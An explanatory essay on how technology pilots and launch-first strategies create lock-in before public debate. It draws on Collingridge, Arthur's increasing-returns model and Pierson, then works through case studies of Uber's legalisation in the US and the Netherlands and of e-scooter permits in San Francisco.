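# How Pilot Programs Lock In Technologies Before Public Deliberation

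## What is a pilot, and how can it settle a question early?

A pilot, or trial, is a use of a technology, limited in time, place or scale, that its sponsors present as a test. Cities have come to rely on pilots to manage new technologies on their streets, including dockless bicycles, electric scooters, driverless buses, delivery robots and streetlights with sensors. Arielle Fleisher and Chris Chou summarize the method as forming a question, testing and evaluating in *Scooters, Bikes and Buses*, an article from SPUR, an urban policy group in the San Francisco Bay Area. Afterwards the city either adopts the technology or drops it.

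A trial is only worth running if its results could lead the city to drop the technology. But a trial can also make the technology harder to drop. By the time councillors ask whether they want it, people are using it, staff have learned to run it, and a company has a stake in keeping it. This is an example of what social scientists call path dependence, in which early events make some later choices easier and others harder. It can end in lock-in, where a choice persists because reversing it is harder than avoiding it would have been. How often pilots end this way is open to dispute, and much seems to depend on how they begin.

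### Three ways to begin

Some services are called pilots only when the company negotiates for approval, after it has launched without clear legal permission and gathered customers. Ride-hailing, the booking of car trips by phone, is the familiar example of this "deploy first, permit later" approach. Nobody wrote down a question for the test to answer or set an end date before the launch.

Other pilots run from the start under an official permit, which may fix the number of vehicles, the months of operation and the conditions. San Francisco, for instance, required every scooter to come with a lock so that riders would not litter the sidewalks with them. The authority has leverage because it can decline to renew the permit. But a permit scheme tends to address only the narrow question of how to run the service well. Fleisher and Chou complain in *Innovation for Who*, the blog post behind the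 SPUR article, that some pilots are not designed around any question. For example, an app or a small vehicle might help people get to and from train stations, but so might different fares or clearer maps. The staff who design the pilot often have no say over fares or maps, so they can only try technology.

In the remaining kind of pilot, the government is the customer. A vendor offers equipment or software free or at a low price, and an agency signs up to see whether it is useful.

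The differences between these pilots show when somebody wants to end one. To end a service that launched without permission, officials have to take it away from people who already use it. A pilot with a permit can end without officials doing anything, because the permit can expire. In a free or cheap government trial, the agency that would have to give up the tool also judges whether it worked.

### What makes a pilot quiet

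Pilots of all these kinds can pass with very little public discussion. Department staff may issue a permit under powers they already hold. A council may approve the pilot by consent vote, in which members pass a batch of routine business together without debate. The decision may also be made through a contract, as it was with the San Diego streetlight sensors that later became police cameras, and then the discussion is about price and supplier. In each case somebody with legal authority approves the pilot, but there is no public hearing on the technology itself.

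Fleisher and Chou describe this as "avoiding political accountability in favor of bureaucratic administration", and they note that it gives technology companies an expedient route. They still see value in pilots, because city governments decide slowly and avoid risk, and a pilot lets them try something while keeping their power to regulate it. They would let agencies adjust a running pilot without going back to the legislature. They also suggest licensing each use for a finite period, which could keep private interests from becoming entrenched. Time limits are a good idea, but if the staff who can adjust the terms can also renew the licence, the end date is a formality and the elected body never considers the renewal.

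The people on the street have even less say. A pedestrian, for example, cannot opt out of a scooter trial on her own sidewalk. In *Testing future societies* (2019), Engels, Wentland and Pfotenhauer compared such experiments with medical studies, which usually require informed consent and let subjects leave. They found individual consent procedures "vastly underdeveloped if not outright absent" in many real-world technology trials. Governments treat the trials as infrastructure projects, which elected representatives approve on everyone's behalf.

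### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, who worked at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston in England, gave the classic account of why it is hard to time the control of a technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that early on, when control is possible, nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, and that by the time the harms are plain, control has become expensive and slow. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his shorter version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

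A new technology becomes hard to change through what Collingridge called entrenchment, as other technologies and the people who use them come to depend on it. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) compares an entrenched technology to a train on a track. Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the remedies. These include keeping several options alive, choosing technologies that perform well despite mistakes, managing entrenchment, and preferring what he called corrigible decisions, meaning ones that people can correct cheaply.

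A pilot is small, so it should produce knowledge while a technology is still easy to change, which seems to be what Collingridge would have prescribed. But the technology starts to become entrenched on the same day that learning begins, and nothing guarantees that people will learn enough in time. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, which leaves it unclear whether a pilot comes early enough. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a technology's effects only become evident as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. A pilot with two hundred scooters can be large enough to create regular riders, but it may reveal little about the clutter that ten thousand would cause.

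Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions behind Collingridge's dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about power places the controller outside the technology. This doesn't fit a city that has announced a pilot, hosted the launch and promised results, because the city is already involved.

### Why fifty users can be enough

The economist W. Brian Arthur supplied a mechanism for the rising cost of change that Collingridge described. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which buyers choose between two technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives the full derivation.

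Buyers arrive one at a time, and each has a natural taste for one of the technologies. What a buyer gets from a technology is the sum of that taste and a small bonus for every earlier adopter. So a buyer who naturally prefers B will still choose A once A's lead over B, counted in adopters, is greater than

(value of B − value of A) ÷ bonus per adopter.

A hypothetical buyer values B at 10 and A at 6, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the same technology. If nobody has bought B yet, the buyer will choose A only when more than 40 people have already bought it, because (10 − 6) ÷ 0.1 = 40.

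| Users A already has | What A is worth | What B is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | B |
| 20 | 8 | 10 | B |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | either |
| 50 | 11 | 10 | A |
| 150 | 21 | 10 | A |

A pilot that gives A 50 users is therefore enough to make a buyer who prefers B choose A, but only while B has fewer than ten users, because the choice depends on A's lead over B rather than A's total. An exclusive trial permit meets this condition by keeping B at zero users.

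Suppose half of all buyers are like this one and the other half are the mirror image, with a taste for A of 10 and for B of 6. Without a pilot, each purchase is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one, like a coin toss. It takes 41 × 41 = 1,681 purchases on average for one technology to get 41 ahead, and A and B are equally likely to do so. From then on, every buyer picks the leader whatever his own taste, so its lead keeps growing. Before that point, people could notice what was happening and argue about it. A pilot that places 50 users with A before the first sale removes that opportunity, because every buyer then picks A from the start.

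Smaller pilots tilt the odds. With a head start of 20 users, A's chance of winning goes from 50 per cent to 61/82, or about 74 per cent. (The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives these chances, but for the even-handed case it prints A's and B's the wrong way round. The figure here follows its general formula, which has them right.)

Undoing the result gets more expensive with every sale. When A leads by 50, a subsidy on B of a little over 1 would win back the next buyer who prefers B. When A leads by 150, it takes more than 11. Arthur therefore found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little once a market has locked in, and he advised any government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the outset. A pilot also tilts the process early, whether or not city officials intend it to.

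A real pilot differs from Arthur's model in several ways. Arthur assumed that nobody owns the technologies or prices them strategically, and he had small accidents in mind as the cause of the early lead. A pilot's sponsor owns the technology and places the fifty users deliberately, so in that respect the model understates the problem. In other respects, it may overstate the problem. Buyers in the model cannot wait, and the bonus never runs out. Arthur notes that if the bonus levels off, both technologies may survive and share the market. Some technologies also get worse with use. His example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites fill up. A larger fleet of shared scooters makes it more likely that one is nearby, but it also leaves more of them underfoot. The lock-in argument depends on whether the net effect is positive, which has to be determined case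 by case.

### From markets to councils

The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the idea to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He uses "path dependence" narrowly, for processes in which each step along a path makes the path harder to leave. This narrow definition is useful because by 2006 the term had become so broad that Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, could describe it as covering nearly any process where somebody claimed to see increasing returns.

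Pierson uses the example of an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The mix stabilises in every run, but nobody can predict the final proportions. Early draws affect them most. Adding three extra red balls at the start raises the final share of red, averaged over many runs, from 50 to 80 per cent, while adding them when the urn already holds fifty of each colour raises it to only about 51.5 per cent.

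Pierson, following Arthur, lists four sources of this kind of momentum, and a pilot can set off all of them. The first is set-up costs. Once an operator has installed chargers or a city has connected a data feed, adding another unit is cheap. The second is learning, by both staff and users. The third is coordination. When a city paints parking bays for scooters, for example, the bays make scooters more useful. The fourth is expectations. If everyone believes the trial will become permanent, rival vendors stay away and agencies plan around it, which helps to make it permanent.

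The economists Liebowitz and Margolis have objected that damage from path dependence should be rare. If people chose as well as they could with what they knew, the outcome is regrettable but nobody could have done better. If a better option was visible at the time, investors would have funded it through its unprofitable early years in order to profit later. Pierson concedes that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing technologies, but he doubts that it works for politics. A city hall that keeps a bad contract has no competitor ready to take its customers. Voters have trouble tracing a poor service to a decision made years before, officials focus on the short term, and the rules for making decisions usually favour whatever exists.

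Markets correct some mistakes made in pilots. A scooter company that loses money will leave town whatever the council thinks. But markets will not correct mistakes that are profitable for the operator and harmful to everyone else.

### A council that changes its answer

To see the political side, suppose a service would bring a town benefits worth 8 over the coming years at a cost of 10. A council that votes beforehand would refuse it, because accepting is worth −2 and refusing is worth 0.

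Now suppose that the service is already running as a pilot when the council votes, and that removing it is worth −3. That figure might include taking out equipment, leaving a contract, retraining staff and the trouble for users who have arranged their days around the service. Keeping it is still worth −2, so the same councillors, with the same values, now vote to keep a service they would have turned down. In general, if a service's net value is below zero but above the value of removing it, the council would reject it before a pilot and keep it once the pilot is running.

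This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of treating money already spent as a reason to keep spending, though people often attribute it to that. The removal cost of 3 lies in the future, and the council can avoid it by carrying on, so a clear-headed council would do the same. Pierson warns in a footnote against calling the effects of path dependence "sunk costs", because economists use that phrase for past outlays that should have no bearing on the present choice, whereas here earlier choices do bear on it. After a free trial, the city has no sunk costs because it has spent nothing, but it still faces the cost of removal.

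This also gives a rough test of whether a trial can inform a decision, which is whether stopping it would cost less than the loss it might reveal. Suppose the council thinks the benefits are equally likely to be 14 or 8, against the same cost of 10. If it can stop for free, it keeps the good service (+4) and drops the bad one (0), for an average of +2. If stopping costs 3, it keeps even the bad service, because continuing loses only 2. The average is then +1, the same as adopting the service without a trial, and no evaluation result would change the decision.

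In real council decisions, these costs fall on different people. The cost of 10 may be spread thinly over taxpayers, pedestrians or everybody who walks past a camera. The cost of 3 falls on users, staff and a company, who know they are affected and will turn up to a meeting. Political scientists would call them a constituency, meaning people and organisations who gain from a technology's use and will defend it. Pierson adds that small differences in political resources can widen over time, because whoever has authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour.

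### Testing the rules along with the machines

Engels and colleagues studied what they call test beds, places where firms and public bodies try out new technology under real conditions in the hope of spreading it. They argue that the people running them are testing ways of governing as well as machines, such as who may use the road, who is liable, and who gets to decide. The people running test beds also adopt the technology in an "as-if" manner, behaving as though it had already proved safe and come to market, because some questions about safety can only be answered by use.

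The evidence comes from two German energy projects, with fieldwork over five years and about three dozen interviews. One of the researchers took part in both projects. The first is the EUREF campus in Berlin, a former gasworks with about 150 companies and research bodies and some 3,500 workers on 5.5 hectares. Because the campus is private and fenced, its managers could write their own traffic rules, which favour electric vehicles, and firms could run self-driving cars and e-scooters there while Germany was still debating whether to allow scooters. Researchers on the campus felt pressure to show visitors working hardware even when they thought it immature. They came to see the purpose as convincing investors, politicians and the public.

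The second project, in the rural region of Anhalt, was not fenced off. It covered more than 3,500 square kilometres and 380,000 inhabitants, and it invited individual citizens into its governing bodies. Few joined, and utilities, municipalities and outside experts filled the places instead. Local members came to feel that outsiders were in control, and the organisation split into a central office in the capital and a local branch.

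Participants in neither place agreed on what they were testing or what would count as failure. Engels and colleagues find that test beds usually have no plan for failure, and they suspect that some flagship projects may be too politically charged ever to fail. Once a test bed exists, investment, shared agendas and expectations build up around it, and they see this as the beginning of path dependence.

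EUREF may show the beginnings of lock-in. Its combined energy and transport systems never spread beyond the campus, which people living nearby compared to a "landed UFO". But its format, a permanent showcase on private ground with relaxed rules, did spread. The investor announced a second EUREF on a former coal-mining site in Essen, and the campus's architects were advising Chinese cities. This supports the claim about governance better than any claim about technology. Two projects, both part of Germany's shift to renewable energy, can show how lock-in happens but not how often.

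### Pilot purgatory

The main objection to this argument is that a great many pilots lead nowhere, so they may not often settle a question early. According to Axios' *Speed bumps on the way to smart cities*, a report from an industry conference in New York, firms that sell connected devices to cities call this "pilot purgatory". Cities test a product before signing a longer contract, the testing drags on, and the contract does not come. The research firm 451 Research found that pilot phases were getting longer across the board. Cities lacked skilled workers to maintain the equipment, departments did not share data, and worries about security caused delays. Beverly Rider, an executive at Hitachi, said that "there's rarely a plan for what happens when the trial phase is over".

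If most pilots fade away, the famous cases are misleading. Suppose 10 out of 100 pilots lock in a technology and 90 fade away, and reporters and scholars write about nine of the first group and three of the second. Anyone who reads the twelve accounts will conclude that three in four pilots lock in a technology, when the true figure is one in ten. These numbers are made up, but the bias is real, because a pilot that ends in a police camera network is more newsworthy than one that ends with a contractor removing its sensors.

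Talk of purgatory comes largely from vendors, who are disappointed by anything short of a long contract. For the city, a stalled trial may be a sensible refusal, or it may leave equipment on its poles for years because nobody has decided either way. Axios also does not report what share of pilots stall, so its reporting is evidence that lock-in is not automatic, but not that it is rare.

Both the Hitachi executive and Engels and colleagues noticed that nobody plans for the end of the trial. Without a plan, a service with devoted users and a well-funded sponsor carries on by default, which can lead to lock-in, while a service without them withers or stalls.

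*The Social Appraisal of Techno-Experiments* (Gerritsen, Savini and Pineda Revilla, 2020) offers some evidence on how a trial will develop, based on two smart electricity grids and two online neighbourhood platforms in Stockholm and Amsterdam. Experiments started by coalitions of large companies, research institutes and government bodies tended to keep growing, as each round attracted money and official interest for the next. The paper calls these whirlpools. Experiments started by engaged individuals tended to scatter into small spin-offs that others adapted to local needs, which it calls mosaics. The initial form of the partnership did much to shape the result, as did the ability of funders and public agencies to steer the project as it went on.

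Four projects are too few to establish a general rule, and a project that keeps attracting grants may still be one that a city can get rid of. Still, the finding fits Arthur's arithmetic, since a coalition with money and official backing can supply the fifty users on the first day. The coalition is also likely to make the trial harder to end, because more of its members will have committed contracts, equipment and reputations to it.

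## How did ride-hailing become legal after it launched?

Ride-hailing companies had no official partners when they started, so they built a coalition of riders and drivers. Uber, the largest, was founded in 2009, but the fight over whether it was legal began in earnest in 2012, when it launched UberX, which let people drive paying passengers in their own cars. Its American rival Lyft worked the same way. By 2019, 49 US states had passed laws allowing ride-hailing.

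American cities had regulated taxis for decades, usually by limiting the number of licences and setting the fares. New York City had about 12,000 taxi licences, known as medallions, and added only about 1,000 in 75 years. UberX drivers had no medallions, and the company's software set the fares.

### From launch to state law

Ride-hailing companies usually entered American cities without asking regulators, according to *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2025). When officials objected, the companies replied that taxi rules did not apply to them because they were technology firms, not taxi firms. This argument only had to be plausible enough to make officials hesitate, because ridership grew in the meantime. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) cites reports that Uber ignored a cease-and-desist order from regulators in San Francisco, its first city.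 When Lyft came to New York in 2014, the state attorney general's office complained to a court that the company had "simply waltzed into New York and set up shop".

The companies also subsidized rides through referral bonuses and low fares. Uber usually kept 20 per cent of each fare. At one point it cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by 25 per cent and covered the difference for drivers. A passenger would then pay $15 for a ride that used to cost $20, and the driver would still receive $16, so Uber would lose a dollar before other expenses. In 2015 the press reported that Uber had lost $470 million on revenue of $410 million.

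Such spending can make commercial sense, because riders attract drivers and drivers attract riders, much like the bonus for earlier adopters in Arthur's model. It also had a political purpose, which commentators described as growing "too big to ban", since every new rider would complain if the service disappeared.

Taxi drivers protested, and many cities acted against the ride-hailing companies. Wen and colleagues count 130 local bans in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. Their broad count includes penalties for ignoring a ban and cases where a company left after a city announced a new rule. Even so, *Uber Über Regulation?* found that 31 of the 40 largest US cities (77.5 per cent) approved the companies, and that regulators rarely enforced the rules harshly even when the companies were operating illegally. Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise not to enforce a law benefits a company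 as much as a change in the law.

When a government threatened to act, Uber turned to its users. After Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop, Uber sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved, who spent the weekend answering hundreds of angry emails. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. A few weeks later, Uber and Lyft had temporary permits. In Illinois, where the legislature had passed a restrictive bill, Uber put a petition in its app and collected 25,000 signatures in the first hour. The governor vetoed the bill.

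In 2015, New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on the growth of ride-hailing. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait, which the company attributed to the mayor's plan, and offered free rides to a protest at City Hall. Users sent more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the city dropped the plan. The city still had the legal power to limit licences, and in 2018 it used that power to freeze new ones.

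Many cities lost the power to regulate ride-hailing through state preemption. After early fights in several large cities, the companies nearly always bypassed local governments and asked state legislatures for a single law that overrode city rules. In 2016 Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states, and Uber and Lyft together had more than Amazon, Microsoft and Walmart combined. Many of the new laws classified the companies separately as "transportation network companies", which exempted them from the ordinary taxi rules.

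Moving the decision to the state also favored Uber over the taxi companies. *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy* (Pelzer, Frenken and Boon, 2019), a study of Uber in the Netherlands, notes that American taxi companies tended to succeed in restricting ride-hailing only where municipalities regulated taxis. Where states were responsible, the many small taxi firms had trouble acting together, while Uber ran the same campaign everywhere from one headquarters.

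### Why riders make a useful constituency

In a 2017 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, Barry and Pollman call this way of doing business "regulatory entrepreneurship". A regulatory entrepreneur enters a trade knowing that the law is unclear or unfavourable, and plans from the outset to get it changed. Most corporate lobbying is defensive. Car manufacturers, for example, lobby against fuel-efficiency standards, but they were not founded on a plan to change the law. Uber's business depended on a change in the law from the start, as did Airbnb's in cities that restricted short-term rentals.

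Asking riders to sign a petition through the app works because it reverses a common imbalance in politics, in which a small group with a lot at stake per person has more influence than a large group with little. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a city has 100,000 riders who would each gain $30 a year from ride-hailing, and 500 medallion owners who would each lose $4,000. The riders would gain $3 million in total and the owners would lose $2 million, but only the owners have enough at stake to spend an evening at a council meeting. Rules that protect the owners can therefore last for decades. Signing a petition in an app takes only a few seconds, however, and $30 is reason enough to do it. If one rider in twenty signs, the council hears from 5,000 riders and at most 500 owners.

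The same method works even when the service does more harm than good. Suppose the extra cars also cost 400,000 other residents $10 each by slowing traffic. That adds $4 million to the losses and leaves the city $3 million worse off overall. But no app connects these residents, and no company has a reason to organise them. A company that launches first creates a group of people who support its service, while its opponents remain as scattered as before.

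According to Barry and Pollman, the strategy tends to succeed when a business can add users quickly and cheaply, which is easier for a software company than for an advertising agency that designs its work for each client. The company should also be in frequent contact with its users and know where they live, so that it can direct their messages to the right legislator. It helps to have wealthy users, because American policy is more likely to change when high earners want it to, and users whose stories arouse sympathy. Uber had both, since it served people who would pay extra for a quick ride home on a rainy night, people in outer boroughs where taxis were scarce, and drivers who needed the income.

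The type of law also matters. Companies can treat a fine as a business expense, but in some states transferring money for customers without a licence is a felony, and the prospect of prison has made mobile-payment companies more cautious. State and local rules are easier to change than national ones, because the campaigns are cheaper and the company can choose where to fight first. When Portland, Oregon, resisted, Uber launched across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in Portland's suburbs. "They basically forced their way into the market and surrounded us," Portland's mayor said.

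The strategy of growing too big to ban works much less well in court, because judges, especially those with life tenure, have little reason to care how many users a company has. Napster, which let people share music files, gained users from the publicity around the copyright suit against it, but it still lost in federal court and went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court and also went bankrupt. Both were fighting national copyright law. These failures suggest that a large user base protects a company from elected officials and the agencies that answer to them, but not necessarily from courts.

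Barry and Pollman are cautiously optimistic about the results, because users presumably support a company when its aims serve their interests. Some people defend launching first as democratic for that reason. But Barry and Pollman also point out that the company will seek the law that suits it best. Tesla sells its cars directly to customers, which many states forbid in order to protect car dealers. It won an exemption in New Jersey that covered only makers of zero-emission vehicles that already had a state licence before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla. Uber pushed for lower insurance requirements and lighter background checks than regulators wanted, and on those points its interests differed from those of its riders.

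### What the petitions achieved

The famous campaigns do not show how often petitions work, so Wen and colleagues looked at every state. They compiled a record for each of the 50 states in each year from 2012 to 2019, which makes 400 "state-years". They noted when each state first passed a law allowing ride-hailing, and how many of four user-protection rules it had adopted after that. The four were

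- insurance above the level that the companies had agreed with insurers in 2015
- fingerprint checks on drivers
- an extra commercial licence for drivers
- an annual vehicle inspection by a third party.

Taxi firms had pressed for all four, and the ride-hailing companies had opposed them. For each state and year, Wen and colleagues recorded whether the companies had asked their users to petition the state government, which the companies did in about one case in ten. They also recorded the companies' share of the state's registered lobbyists.

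A Cox model estimates how much each factor raised or lowered the rate at which states legalised ride-hailing. A Poisson model, which suits small counts, estimates effects on the number of rules in the 220 state-years after legalisation. Both models control for other influences, including taxi protests, lobbying by taxi firms, local bans, the party in control, income, population and the laws of neighbouring states.

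The companies did not choose at random which states to run petitions in. If they ran them where a law was about to pass anyway, the petitions would look more effective than they were. Wen and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, meaning something that predicts petitions but does not itself affect ride-hailing laws. They chose protests by Airbnb hosts. Airbnb was growing in the same years and the same large cities and faced similar bans, so Uber was more likely to be campaigning where Airbnb hosts were protesting. But Airbnb wanted different bills, which went to different legislative committees. Using a technique called a control function, the researchers predicted from the protests where petitions would take place. They then added the part that the prediction missed to their main model, which can control for the companies' unmeasured reasons for campaigning in a particular state.

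| | Legalisation | Number of user-protection rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked users to petition the state | more than 4 times as likely | over 75% higher |
| Companies' share of lobbyists rose by one standard deviation | almost 50% more likely | 20% lower |

Petitions and lobbying were both associated with legal status, but petitions were also associated with stricter rules and lobbying with lighter ones. The 75 per cent increase in strictness was modest in absolute terms, at about 0.6 of a rule, because states that had legalised ride-hailing had on average 0.83 of the four rules. By 2019 only 14 states required third-party inspections, ten required the higher insurance, ten required the extra licence and five required fingerprints.

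Wen and colleagues do not claim that these associations are causal. Ride-hailing and home-sharing are the two largest parts of the "sharing economy", and their success in a legislature may be linked, which would undermine the instrument. The association is strong, but the exact size of the fourfold figure is uncertain because the Cox model includes all 400 state-years, even those after a state had legalised the service, which a standard analysis of this type would leave out. The existence of a campaign seems to have mattered more than its size. The number of people who signed made no measurable difference to either outcome, although the data on signatures were patchy and came from archived web pages and news reports.

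Wen and colleagues tested four explanations for the stricter rules, and three of them survived.

The compromise explanation, that the companies accepted strict rules in exchange for legal status, failed when Wen and colleagues tested it. If it were right, petitions should have had little connection with the rules states passed after the companies became legal, but the connection remained when the researchers looked only at those rules. In the same test, lobbying was also associated with more rules, an odd result they do not discuss. The companies may have hired lobbyists where new rules were already on the way.

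Political attention was one of the explanations that the evidence did not rule out. Petitions were more strongly associated with both legalisation and stricter rules in states where the two parties held similar numbers of seats and legislators therefore had more reason to worry about the next election.

Where the press had recently run many stories about passenger safety, petitions did less to bring about legalisation and more to bring about strict rules. Campaigns that drew attention to ride-hailing also drew attention to its dangers. In 2014 and 2015 alone, there were 102 allegations of assault and 395 of sexual harassment involving Uber and Lyft drivers.

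The last explanation is that users "went rogue" and asked for things the company did not want. In 54 per cent of the campaigns, users could edit the message before sending it. Those campaigns were associated with stricter rules, while campaigns with a fixed message showed no reliable link to strictness. Both types were associated with legalisation. Wen and colleagues could not read the messages, so they call this evidence only suggestive.

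Like Uber, riders wanted the service to exist, but many also wanted safe drivers and proper insurance. Such users can stop a government from banning a service while leaving it fairly free to regulate, so launching first need not settle everything. Uber seems to have noticed that its riders' support was limited in this way. Its petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while the number of its lobbyists kept growing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the power of such companies may owe less to their users than to what they do behind the scenes.

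### UberPop in the Netherlands

Uber tried much the same approach in the Netherlands and lost. Pelzer and colleagues reconstructed the case from 322 newspaper articles and from interviews with officials, taxi representatives, journalists and the responsible Secretary of State, Wilma Mansveld. Uber did not take part, so its side comes from its public statements.

Uber arrived in late 2012 with UberBlack, which used professional drivers in suits and cost about 20 per cent more than a taxi. It broke some minor rules, such as the requirement to print receipts, and the ministry in charge of taxis tolerated this. In July 2014 Uber launched UberPop, the equivalent of the American UberX, in which drivers with no taxi licence used their own cars. Officials and taxi organisations said from the first day that it was illegal.

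Uber answered that UberPop was "ridesharing", a relative of carpooling, and that a taxi law from 2000 could not have accounted for smartphones. It invited members of parliament to a breakfast two months after the launch and sent the ministry a legal template from the United States. More than 16,000 people signed its petition. But in December 2014 a court confirmed that the service was illegal. Early in 2015 licensed drivers chased and threatened UberPop drivers in several cities, and the ministry stepped up its prosecutions. Uber paid the fines, but drivers still risked a criminal record. In March its Amsterdam headquarters were raided.

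In May 2015 Mansveld announced a looser taxi law. Taxis would no longer need taximeters or printed receipts, but they would still have to be dedicated vehicles with blue licence plates and an on-board computer that recorded trips and working hours. Those requirements ruled out private cars. Uber launched a cheaper service with licensed drivers in September and closed UberPop in November.

Parliament had by then voted to let cities set up "experimental spaces" where the normal taxi rules did not apply. This offered UberPop the official trial it had never had, but by February 2019 no municipality had set up such a space.

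Pelzer and colleagues blame Uber's tactics for much of the failure. The company did everything at once, so the argument turned to whether cheap rides from amateurs were legal before the public could discuss whether they were a good idea. The ministry also refused to work with Uber on new rules while the company was breaking the existing ones. Pelzer and colleagues suggest that Uber might have done better to suspend UberPop after the court ruling and negotiate. Perhaps so, but Uber had succeeded with the same tactics in San Francisco and Virginia, so the Dutch setting must explain much of the difference.

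Taxi law in the Netherlands was national, and a single ministry both wrote the policy and enforced it. So Uber could not begin in friendlier suburbs around a reluctant city, as it had done in Portland, or turn to a higher level of government to override the ministry. Uber found allies in parliament and in the economics ministry, but neither was in charge of taxis.

Dutch riders also had less to gain than American riders. The Dutch taxi market had been open since 2000 to anyone who met the conditions, so it had no fixed number of licences like those that made taxis scarce in American cities. Amsterdam residents also cycled and used public transport far more than Americans. About 80 per cent of the taxi industry's revenue came from contracts, such as transport for patients, which left Uber to compete for the rest. When UberPop closed, riders could still order a car from the same app, so they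 lost little. The drivers lost the most, and some had already been prosecuted.

The existing system also had supporters. The government had spent heavily on subsidies for the on-board computer and had recently been criticized for a series of failed IT projects, so it was reluctant to abandon this one. Licensed taxi drivers supported the computer because it kept newcomers out. Lock-in around the older technology helped keep the new one from taking hold. One case is not enough to determine which of these differences mattered most, but most of them fit the conditions that Barry and Pollman describe, including the personal penalties for people who took part.

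### When drivers and companies disagreed

Drivers were the other half of the constituency that Uber built. In its advertisements against Mayor de Blasio's cap, drivers said the work had rescued them from unemployment and unpaid mortgages. Drivers and the company both wanted to keep the service legal, but once it was legal, they had opposing interests in how to divide the fare and the risk.

The central dispute was whether drivers were employees, with rights such as a minimum wage and overtime pay, or independent contractors. Drivers in California were already suing Uber over this by 2015. Wen and colleagues left the question out of their measure of strictness because it entered the debate over regulation only in 2018, after most states had passed ride-hailing laws.

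A California law that took effect in 2020 threatened to make many drivers employees. Uber, Lyft and other app companies sponsored a ballot measure, Proposition 22, to exempt themselves, and voters approved it that November. Drivers remained contractors, with some guarantees on pay and benefits. The public voted directly, but about eight years after UberX began, when the question was the terms on which drivers would work and no longer whether the state should have the service at all. In 2025 the legislature moved partly back toward the 2020 law by letting ride-hailing drivers unionize and bargain with the companies while remaining contractors.

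## What did official trials of e-scooters decide?

Shared electric scooters reached American streets in much the same way as Uber, but cities had more power over them. Officials could remove rental scooters from city sidewalks, whereas ride-hailing drivers use private cars that look like any others. Many cities used that leverage to turn an uninvited service into an official trial.

### Scooters first, permits second

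Bird, a start-up, put the first shared fleet of e-scooters on the streets of Santa Monica, California, in September 2017. Riders unlocked a scooter with a phone for $1, paid 15 cents a minute and left it where they finished. Nineteen months later, Mason (2019), in *E-Scooters in Eugene, Oregon*, counted 14 companies in 97 American cities. Americans took 38.5 million scooter trips in 2018, more than on station-based shared bicycles.

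Rivalry helps to explain the speed, because once one company stopped waiting for permission, the others lost customers by waiting. According to Fortune's *The New Battle Between Cities and Ride Sharing Apps* (2018), Bird's competitor LimeBike, later called Lime, promised not to launch anywhere without local officials' approval. While LimeBike was negotiating in Austin, Texas, Bird launched there without permission. The city impounded dozens of Bird's scooters but indicated that it would not shut the service down, so LimeBike moved in as well. Bird's chief legal officer, David Estrada, said that Bird had gone to San Francisco largely because rivals were already there.

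Estrada also argued that launching first had led to better rules "because now we have data". He had a point, since a city with no scooters cannot measure how people park them. But by then San Franciscans had taken tens of thousands of rides, and Fortune found that officials were not proposing to shut the companies down, despite the outcry from residents. Estrada's main worries were parking restrictions and limits on fleet size.

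### San Francisco, Santa Monica and Portland

In April 2018 San Francisco's city attorney, Dennis Herrera, sent cease-and-desist letters to Bird, LimeBike and Spin, calling their business practices unlawful and a public nuisance. Scooters blocked sidewalks, and people rode them there illegally. The next day the city's elected supervisors passed a bill requiring permits.

San Francisco banned the scooters and then opened a trial on 15 October 2018, according to Streetsblog California's *Cap the Number of Scooters in SF?* Only two companies, Scoot and Skip, received permits, for 625 scooters each. Bird received none, and for a time it got around the rules by renting out personal scooters for $24.99 a month and delivering them to customers' homes.

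In a survey for the trial, 42 per cent of riders said they would otherwise have gone by car, nearly all of them with Uber or Lyft. But 61 per cent of those surveyed were white, compared with 41 per cent of the city's residents. Streetsblog California blamed the fleet cap, because a company that sends a fifth of its 625 scooters to a large, spread-out district has only 125 there, too few for anyone to count on finding one. That is plausible, but the cap can't be the whole explanation, because the typical rider in Santa Monica, a much smaller city that allowed far more scooters, was also a young man with a high income.

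Bird later got into San Francisco through Scoot. When Scoot (2021) applied for a new permit in March 2021, it named Bird as its parent company, and its scooters were Bird designs. The city had chosen between companies on their merits, but a company with a permit can change owners. Bird may have had other reasons to buy Scoot, though a permit that keeps competitors out is clearly valuable to a company without one.

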